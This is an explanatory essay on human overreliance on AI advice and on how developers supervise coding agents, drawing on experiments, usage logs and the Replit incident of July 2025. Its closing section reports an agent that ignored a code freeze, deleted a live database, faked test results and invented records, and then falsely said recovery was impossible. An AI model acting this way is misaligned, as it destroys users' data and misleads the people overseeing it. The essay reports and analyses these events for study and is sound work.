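*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five studies with 3,132 people recruited online. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon or a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. Participants could decline to answer by writing "I don't know"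 or leaving the box blank. When neither a developer nor the AI knows enough, the developer can do something similar by leaving a feature out or asking a colleague.

In the first two studies, nothing depended on the answers. People without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions in one study and 44% in the other, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, and three better-known models the researchers tried were often right about these films, though all three failed on the hardest question. Someone used to such models could reasonably have taken the advice. The studies show that people relied too much on the advice, since they followed wrong answers, but they do not show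 that people were foolish to do so given what they knew.

### Ten cents for a right answer

In Study 2, the researchers gave half of 812 participants access to the chatbot. They also raised the stakes for about half of each group, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 repeated this with 843 people and a reminder of the payment rule on every question. In Study 4, with 853 people, the chatbot's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines and writing tools.

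| Change when money was at stake | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, with AI | 1% to 2% | 2% to 8% | 1% to 7% |
| Declined to answer, without AI | 17% to 21% | 32% to 41% | 35% to 39% |
| Answered correctly, with AI | 10% to 17% | 11% to 16% | 7% to 14% |
| Answered correctly, without AI | 28% to 33% | 28% to 27% | 27% to 27% |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 to 4.93 | 5.27 to 4.53 | Shown automatically |

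In Study 2, the money made people ask for less advice and get more answers right, but they still almost never declined to answer. In Studies 3 and 4, it also made people with AI decline more often, though far less often than people without AI. The reminders may explain the difference, but Study 3 also dropped a question about confidence that had followed every answer in Study 2. The researchers suspected that this question had encouraged guessing, so the larger effect cannot be attributed to the reminders alone.

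Asking for less advice probably explains only part of the gain in correct answers. In Study 2, people with money at stake went without advice on about 8% more of the questions. They would have needed to get nearly all of those right to raise their score by seven points. The evidence from Study 4 is clearer. Everyone there had to see the advice, and the share of correct answers still doubled, so some people must have rejected the AI's answer after seeing it.

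Even so, people with money at stake scored only between 14% and 17%. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11%, because two of the 18 recorded answers that the researchers used as advice would have counted as correct.

The payment rule made answering worthwhile only for someone with more than a 50% chance of being right. In Study 2, people who had AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering must usually have seemed worthwhile to them, but they were right 17% of the time. Under the stated rule, they would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, while declining all six would have cost nothing. People without AI rated their confidence at 37.7, were right 33% of the time and would have lost about 7 cents each.

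In the checking rule, the money raised L (the loss from an unnoticed error), but people with AI still greatly underestimated p (the chance that the answer was wrong). Their average confidence was almost the same with money at stake (73.5) as without it (75.9). Raising the stakes does little to make people check an answer when they are already fairly sure it is right.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, money increased the rate of declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. So people with AI did respond to the stakes, but they declined much less often to begin with.

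### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

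Their three studies, with 1,372 people, used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is five cents. Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

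In Study 1, people working without AI solved 46% of the problems. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it followed its wrong advice 80% of the time.

This 80% probably includes many people who thought about the problem. The researchers didn't ask for an answer before showing the advice, so they couldn't tell who had changed a right answer to a wrong one. People without AI got more than half of the problems wrong, and the mistake they were most likely to make was the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who worked out that answer and then saw the chatbot give the same one would count as having surrendered. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence that wrong advice did harm. It understates the harm to people who consulted the chatbot, though, because it includes problems on which people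 never opened it.

In Study 2, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without AI, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 47% to 33%. But people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%), because they already followed so much of it.

### Pay together with feedback

Study 3 tested whether people could do better when they had a reason to. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

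| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accepted right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the problem without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved it when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved it when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows cover only problems on which people consulted the chatbot. On these problems, people rejected more of the wrong advice and accepted more of the right advice, so their reliance became better calibrated. The film studies could not show this because their AI was almost never right, and a person who distrusted everything it produced would have seemed to have excellent judgement.

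People with pay and feedback still followed 58% of the wrong advice. They scored 19 points lower when the AI was set to be wrong than when they worked alone, compared with 12 points lower for the other group. The difference between those gaps could be chance, since each person solved only one problem without AI. Pay and feedback made people better at the problems generally, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice relative to what people could do unaided.

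In both sets of experiments, incentives improved reliance but left a great deal of overreliance. The earlier example involved a script with a 5% chance of a harmful error and $100,000 at stake. If its reviewer rejected wrong output at the rates in Study 3, pay and feedback would cut the average loss from $4,000 to about $2,900. A reading that caught 80% of errors would cut it to $1,000.

### Was it the pay or the feedback?

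Participants in Study 3 got either both pay and feedback or neither, so Shaw and Nave cannot separate their effects. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort, while feedback also tells them how often the AI is wrong. The chatbot was set to be wrong about half the time, so people with feedback who kept following it would soon have noticed. People without feedback could finish the survey believing that it had been right every time.

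An experiment without AI tested the effects of pay and a hint separately. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, gave 1,210 people ten problems of the same type and then unexpectedly asked them to try again. Some were offered ten pence for each correct answer on the second attempt, some saw a hint that the most common wrong answer was wrong, some got both, and the rest got neither. Among the 1,042 people in the main analysis, those who got neither corrected 13% of their errors. Pay alone raised this to 16%, the hint alone to 23%, and both together to 27%.

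The hint had about three times the effect of the pay, but it was more useful than the feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment because it ruled out a particular answer while people could still change theirs. Shaw and Nave's participants learned that they were wrong only after answering, so the feedback could help them only with later problems. The results of Sirota and colleagues make it plausible, but don't show, that feedback mattered more than pay in Study 3.

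Participants in the film studies received no feedback on each answer, so the results suggest what pay can do without it. With pay, people who had AI answered five to seven percentage points more questions correctly. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, pay and feedback together added 15 points when the AI was set to be wrong. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since people can solve a reasoning problem by thinking harder but can't work out a detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle if they never saw the film.

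### Feedback when errors surface late

High stakes at work, like the pay in these experiments, give people a reason to get things right, but they do not automatically provide the feedback. If pay produced most of the improvement in Study 3, people should catch more of an AI's errors as the stakes of their work rise. But if most of it came from feedback, a developer who moves from a prototype to a payroll system could care far more about the result and still be little better at knowing when to check the AI's output.

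Some feedback comes once code is in production. A crash may set off an alarm within seconds, and customers complain when they cannot log in. But a rounding error in invoices may go unnoticed until an audit, and a security hole may never be found if nobody attacks it. By the time an error is discovered, the person who accepted the code may have changed jobs or moved to a newer AI that makes different mistakes, so they learn little from it about when to check.

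Missing feedback can also cause the drift through familiarity described earlier. Suppose an AI makes a harmful error in 5% of scripts, but only one error in ten is discovered within a year. A developer who counts every known failure correctly will still estimate the error rate at 0.5%, and so will leave many scripts unread that are worth reading.

A team can create some of the missing feedback by reading a random sample of the scripts it has accepted. If a reading costs $30 and catches 80% of errors, as in the earlier examples, reading 25 scripts would cost $750 and find one harmful error on average. If only $50 is at stake in each script, these readings are not worth their cost as ordinary checks. But they would also help the team estimate p for hundreds of other scripts, a benefit the checking rule omits because it considers one piece of work at a time. A sample of 25 would give only a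 rough estimate, so the team would need to repeat the exercise. It would also need to tell the people who had accepted the faulty scripts.

### Would larger stakes make a difference?

Ten or twenty cents is a tiny sum, which probably makes these experiments understate what serious consequences can do. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why with a simple model. A person who wants to maximise their reward, and knows how accurate they and the AI are, will accept the AI's answer when

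P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person would be right, λ is the cost of the effort of solving the problem, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

In the film studies, γ and β were both ten cents. If answering without the AI takes four cents' worth of effort, the last term is 4/20, or 0.2. Someone with a 60% chance of being right alone would accept an answer from an AI that was right only 45% of the time. With $10 to gain or lose, the same effort would justify accepting an AI at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the person. By this reasoning, much of the overreliance in low-stakes experiments could be a sensible way to save effort, and it should shrink as the stakes rise.

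But the model assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. Participants in the film studies seem to have greatly overestimated its accuracy, and a larger bonus alone would not have corrected that. The bonuses were also large relative to the basic fee of £0.30, since six right answers would have more than doubled a participant's pay.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger sums on 1,236 students in Nairobi, again without AI. Some could earn about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income. The larger bonus made people spend about 40% longer on each question. On problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%, but the researchers found no significant improvement on the other tasks. Shaw and Nave used problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection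 Test, so larger bonuses might have helped their participants somewhat. When people lack the knowledge or method a task requires, a larger bonus may mostly make them spend more time on it.

How an employer divides the money may also matter. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify objects in distorted images with an AI's help, and kept the maximum payment the same for everyone. People relied less on wrong advice and performed better when part of their pay became a bonus for solving problems themselves, offered only where the AI's confidence was low. Offering the bonus on every image led some to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. An employer who wants people to check AI output more when the stakes are higher may therefore do better to reward checking on selected work than on all of it.

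### Crowd workers and professionals

Crowd workers earn more per hour by finishing quickly, so they may accept more wrong advice than professionals would, which would make overreliance look worse than it is in serious work. But this cannot fully explain the overreliance, because Shaw and Nave ran their first study in person at a university laboratory, and participants still followed 80% of the wrong advice. Professionals also hurry, and experience with a tool that usually works may make them less suspicious of it.

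The participants also had no job, licence or reputation to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automated aids. By leaving out liability, the experiments therefore probably understate the benefit of real stakes. They could overstate it where following the approved tool is easier to defend than overruling it. For example, a doctor may find it harder to justify rejecting a correct AI diagnosis than accepting a wrong one.

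### Tools for checking, and advice made wrong on purpose

Neither set of experiments gave participants a way to check the AI's output comparable to a developer running a test on code. The results therefore probably overstate how much people would over-rely on AI in a well-equipped workplace. They may also understate the benefit of incentives, because participants who wanted to check had few ways to do so. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the films, so some of their participants may have checked.

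These experiments make the AI wrong on purpose, and far more often than it is in most work, which exaggerates the total harm from following its advice. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, someone who follows 80% of its wrong answers is misled in only 4% of all cases. But frequent errors also give people good reason to stay alert if they learn about them, as those who got feedback did in Shaw and Nave's Study 3. People tend to watch a highly reliable system less closely, so they may reject its wrong advice less often than participants did in that study.

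*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, avoided both problems. Crowd workers who could search the web judged whether sentences from real AI responses were accurate. Some had help from an AI assistant, whose mistakes were unplanned. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of people working without it. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They relied on it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found.

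## Usage logs: how supervision of coding agents changes with experience

The experiments lasted minutes, and researchers chose the tasks. Developers use coding agents on their own projects for months, and the companies that run the agents keep logs. The logs record what developers did, not what they remember or intended, so they can show how reliance changes with experience. Their main weakness is that they rarely record the stakes of the work.

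### Anthropic's two samples

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could approve each action or turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic linked Claude Code sessions to accounts to compare newer and more experienced users among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. It counted interruptions per *turn*, meaning everything the agent does from receiving a message until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

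The second sample came from the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic randomly selected 998,481 *tool calls*, each a single action such as editing a file or sending an email. It could not group these calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading them, so Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but does not treat them as exact measurements.

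### Less approval and more interruption

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every step can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This change could make sense under the checking rule, because answering dozens of routine requests takes attention (c), while watching the overall direction of the work may catch more of the errors that matter (a higher d).

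The same figures could also arise if experienced users have gradually come to underestimate how often the agent makes harmful errors. They may interrupt more only because they no longer have a chance to refuse. Anthropic's breakdown of the interruptions gives some support to this reading. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If that mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or a correction rose with experience only from about 1.6 to 2.9 per hundred turns.

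An interruption can also come too late. Someone watching an agent rewrite a web page over ten minutes has time to stop it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Watching an agent can replace approving its actions beforehand only when the user has time to stop a mistake or can undo it.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may not reflect a change in anyone's behaviour. A person who signed up after 19 September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and they make up a growing share of the sample as the session count rises. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, so some new users may have taken a while to change the setting.

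### How risky the actions were

Most actions in the API sample carried little risk. Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

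Even a small share of irreversible actions can affect many sessions. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each request sets off around ten actions. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, there would be about one irreversible action for every three sessions. This is only a rough estimate because the 0.8% comes from the API, not Claude Code.

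The risk scores are also rough. Claude gave an average risk of 2.2 to agents that trade cryptocurrency on their own for profit, which seems low given that they can lose their owners' money. Deploying fixes to production web applications scored 3.6. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions, such as stealing passwords, were security tests.

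People seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complexity is a poor substitute for stakes, since a compiler that nobody will ever use is complex but harmless. The lower involvement would therefore be the reverse of the architects' rule only if the complex tasks were also the serious ones.

### Approving almost everything

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic check would replace most permission requests in Claude Code. In this *auto mode*, a separate AI classifier examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests switched off.

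A 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were willing to disagree about the direction of the work. But users can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that they found a danger in it.

Anthropic therefore tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Improvement in the agent cannot explain this fall, because the commands were just as dangerous late in a session as early on. Anthropic's *How we built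 Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue".

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer connected to a live database. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. But if real users are similarly inattentive, turning on automatic approval removes much less protection than it seems to. If people refuse 14% of the requests they should refuse, d is 0.14, compared with 0.8 for the careful reading in the earlier examples.

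Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is safer, but the same gap could appear if people switch to manual approval for higher-stakes work, such as changes to live systems. Manual sessions would then contain more damage to live systems even if approving by hand helps prevent it. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions personally when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

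### Logs from open-source projects

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with eight widely used coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% some months later. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding, but they measured only who wrote the code, so a session in which the developer read every line and changed nothing would also count.

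Developers interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the months, and corrected or rejected its work after about 46% of turns. They objected about as often in vibe coding sessions as in others, so they were still paying some attention. But vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. An automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and the kinds of project may have differed. Still, the gap suggests that users miss some problems even when they object often, perhaps because they object to the ones they can see.

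The two sets of logs differ on how often Claude Code asks for clarification, a check that matters more as approval declines. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. People who rely on the agent to ask when something is unclear may therefore find that it seldom does.

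In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who reviewed pull requests that agents submitted to open-source projects in 2025. A *pull request* is a proposed change that someone reviews before it enters a project. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

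Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that people whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers write most of them when they find something wrong. Better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read as carefully as before. The researchers did not measure code quality directly and accept that they cannot rule out improvement. Approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience and not with the date, which is evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers may have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, which could also have improved the code.

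Experience with a project seems to affect supervision differently from experience with the tool. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) covers 6,819 accepted pull requests from coding agents. Core developers reviewed them in more depth than occasional contributors, who tended to merge them even when verification was incomplete.

### What the logs would have to record

None of these logs shows whether the same person supervises production work more closely than throwaway work. Suppose two developers each split their sessions equally between production and throwaway work, and both go from 20% automatic approval to 40% as they gain experience.

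| | Production sessions | Throwaway sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% to 10% | 30% to 70% | 20% to 40% |
| Emil | 20% to 40% | 20% to 40% | 20% to 40% |

Dana has relaxed her supervision only where errors would do little harm, while Emil has relaxed his everywhere. To tell them apart, a log would have to record what the agent could access in each session. Software could record much of this automatically, such as whether the agent had the password to a live database or whether its changes would go straight to customers.

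Even then, Emil might be right to relax if the agent had improved or if he watched it more closely on live systems. A log would therefore also have to record the errors users missed. Interrupting 9% of turns is excellent supervision if the agent goes wrong in only those turns, but poor if it goes wrong in 30%. As with accepted scripts, checking a random sample of each kind of session would give an estimate of the missed errors.

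The record would also have to continue after the session ended. Anthropic says in its June 2026 study that it cannot see whether people later use the code or discard it. Researchers would have to link each session to the software now in use to see whether code had been promoted.

For now, the nearest substitute is a survey by Wu and colleagues, which asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Developers seem to carry a personal style of delegating from one kind of work to another. But stakes can vary within an activity, since a developer might be testing a payroll system or a card game, and the remaining 70% of the variation could include adjustment to stakes, which the survey did not measure.

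For six of seven types of agent action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving requests without close review more often than other respondents. This is the opposite of tiering, though the comparison is between different people, whose employers may have other safeguards. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by examining requests more closely. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more approval without close review.

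Yet 65% of respondents wanted agents to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Many developers would apparently like the tool to identify which changes need closer supervision. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents instead set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it awkward to supervise some commands more strictly than others.

### Developers who read less of their code

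In the vibe coding videos that Sarkar and Drosos analysed, developers asked for a change, scanned the code quickly, tried out the application and then asked for the next change or edited the code by hand. Their trust grew as results worked, but they renewed it through further checks instead of accepting output blindly. This resembles the supervision that Anthropic attributes to experienced users. However, the researchers chose five videos from a list of 35, looking for realistic projects and developers who explained their thinking aloud. The videos therefore cannot show how people treat toy projects, or how developers' checking changes after six months of working without an audience.

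In May 2026, Willison reported that he no longer read every line of his production code. He felt guilty about this and asked whether using unread code in production was responsible. He had also come to value evidence of use over tests and documents, because a convincing set of those now takes half an hour to generate. He would rather know that somebody has used a program every day for two weeks. Daily use is a good check only for faults that users notice.

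Willison checked far more in later work, when the risk was clear. In September 2026, he and a colleague, Alex Garcia, released security fixes for Datasette, his tool for publishing databases on the web. They had three AI models audit the code, then spent almost a week making and reviewing the fixes. For most of the problems, one person produced the test and the other produced the repair, so that both had looked at each problem. Unlike the logs, this example shows one person treating different work differently, but it is a single case, and outside reports of security faults had prompted the effort.

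Willison also describes a much larger project that nobody could have checked by reading. Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language, which added more than a million lines of code. Sumner began the rewrite as an experiment and did not expect it to work, but after a few days most of Bun's existing tests were passing, and Sumner decided to put the new version into use. The tests made about a million individual checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Other agents also looked for faults in the code. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and few users have noticed any change. So an experiment can go into production mostly unread without drift, if somebody recognises that it is no longer an experiment and has strong evidence from outside the new code that it works.

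### Normalization of deviance

Willison saw an element of *normalization of deviance* in his own habits, in which a relaxed standard comes to seem normal. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had warned in the hours before the launch that cold weather could endanger the rubber O-ring seals.

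The University of Chicago Press's *The Normalization of Deviance* notes that O-ring damage had appeared on flights before the warning. Each time, engineers and managers acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, decided the risk was acceptable and launched again. They then judged the next case of damage against what they had last accepted rather than the original design standard. Each step looked small, but after several years they were accepting damage they would have rejected at the beginning.

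Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies let unreliable AI output trigger consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and then drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He is especially concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. A record of safe sessions is weak evidence against this danger, because attackers choose when to strike and may not have tried yet. Rehberger also points to agents that have caused damage by accident, including by wiping a production database, as Replit's agent did in July 2025.

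The change in the logs only partly fits Vaughan's account. NASA's engineers saw damaged seals and reinterpreted the damage, whereas a developer who turns on automatic approval after 200 good sessions may have had no warning to explain away. That developer could still have drifted by coming to expect fewer errors, but the reinterpretation of warnings, the most distinctive part of Vaughan's account, would be missing. The closest match is a result from Wu and colleagues. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. But the developers may have relaxed their review before they heard of any incident, and someone else's incident is a weaker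 warning than the damage NASA's engineers saw on their own rockets.

Improvements in the agents also explain part of the change. In Anthropic's June study, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing and data analysis meanwhile grew from about 10% of sessions to 20%, which would lower the share spent fixing code even if the code were no better. With those sessions excluded, the share still fell from about 37% to 24%. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. There has also been progress on prompt injection. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of the 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models running in auto mode succeeded.

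These results make some relaxation reasonable, but they do not show that people relaxed by the right amount or in the right places. The drop in time spent fixing code reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software also rose from 14% to 21%, so more of the work may now touch live systems. Improvement is the simplest explanation for the slow changes over months, while fatigue is the simplest explanation for the testers' fall from 17% to 5% within a session. Normalization of deviance remains a plausible explanation for the behavior of some individuals and companies, but proving it would require evidence that they saw warnings and lowered their standards anyway.

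Vaughan's account suggests that a team could guard against it by comparing its current checks with the standard it first set, and asking what evidence justified each departure. A comparison with last month's checks would rarely show much change. A team that began by reading all production code might stop reading simple database queries after checking 600 of them without finding a harmful error. By the earlier calculation, that is good evidence that fewer than 0.5% contain one. If the team stopped only because no customer had complained, it would have no such evidence and should go back to reading them.

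## Replit and SaaStr, July 2025: a trial project with live data

Usage logs seldom record what a coding agent could have damaged, but one incident in July 2025 is better documented because the user posted about his project almost every day. Replit runs a website where people build and host software, and its agent can produce a working app for someone who does not program. The user, Jason Lemkin, is an investor who founded SaaStr, a company serving businesses that sell software by subscription. He spent nine days building an app with the agent, which then deleted the app's database of records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent also wrongly told him that the records could not be recovered.

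### From a toy to a product for sale

In SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future But Roll Your Own*, Lemkin describes building his first Replit app, a rough copy of an existing product, in a few hours "just for fun". He then began a second project "for real", which he hoped people would pay for. After two and a half days he thought it was 5% to 10% finished.

In the same post, he matched his use of vibe coding to the stakes. He considered it ideal for prototypes, internal tools and niche products, but would still buy any software that had to "work flawlessly at 3 AM". His new project didn't fit well in either group, because he meant it to be a commercial product but was still finding out whether he could build one.

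*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) puts Lemkin's posts on X in chronological order, starting on 10 July. On 12 July Lemkin estimated that he spent about 80% of his time on quality control. He did not edit code, so this meant clicking around the app, finding faults and asking the agent to fix them. From this he could tell whether the app worked, but not what the agent might do to the database next.

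On 13 July, Day 4, the agent added invented people to the database and overwrote it "without asking". In *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Gil calls this the company's actual database, which implies that it already held real records. In his own account, Lemkin doesn't say when those records were added. The agent made up more data on 14 July, and on 15 July Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to protect the parts that worked.

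By Day 7, 16 July, the agent had also faked test results by writing fixed values into them. Lemkin was still enthusiastic. In SaaStr's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the vibe coding bill*, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and gave himself a 50% chance of reaching a commercial-grade app without a developer. He had spent $607.70 on top of his subscription in three and a half days. He also listed "full control and understanding of every line" among the benefits, but this is hard to believe because he worked only through prompts.

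His trust collapsed the next day. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his complaint that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day" and covered up faults with fake data and reports. But he kept building with it, so his reliance hardly changed.

### The freeze, the deletion and the recovery

Lemkin responded to the false reports by writing to the agent to impose a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change a system. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and a file in the project also required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin's account from some days later, reports eleven warnings in capital letters,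 but the agent kept changing code.

On 18 July Lemkin announced that Replit had deleted the whole database. Gil dates the deletion to Day 8, while Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered it on Day 9. Both could be right, since he had been working into the early hours.

According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the agent had run "npm run db:push". A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the latest code. Developers often run it on test data, where a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. Here the agent ran it on a database of records that the company wanted to keep.

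The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation for a failure whether or not it is true. In another message, the agent wrote that "months of work" had been lost, although the project was nine days old.

The number of deleted records, usually given as 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, is also uncertain. SaaStr repeats these figures, but Tom's Hardware attributes them to the agent, which had been adding fictional people since Day 4, so some of the deleted executives may never have existed. According to heise online, Lemkin confirmed that the agent had deleted real data, though from what he called a demo app.

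The agent then claimed that a *rollback*, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. In a post on 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces, he reported that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Had he believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered.

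He told Fortune (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025) that if he had known how often AI systems "lie", "the same things would have happened", except that he would have challenged the claim about the database. Distrust alone would therefore have helped him recover the data but not prevented the deletion. He had already distrusted the agent on Day 8, but it had kept its access.

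He tried another freeze after the deletion. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes him as saying the agent broke it within seconds.

### Rising stakes and unchanged access

| Date | What the agent could damage | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 July | A new app and a few days' work | Rollback, testing by hand |
| 13–14 July | Also the company's real records, by Gil's account | The same |
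| 15–16 July | Also a week's work on an app meant for sale | The same, plus isolating each day's changes |
| 17–18 July | All of this | The same, plus a written freeze |

As the stakes rose, Lemkin added protection twice in three days, but every measure either relied on the agent to obey or helped only after the damage. The agent's write access to the live records never changed.

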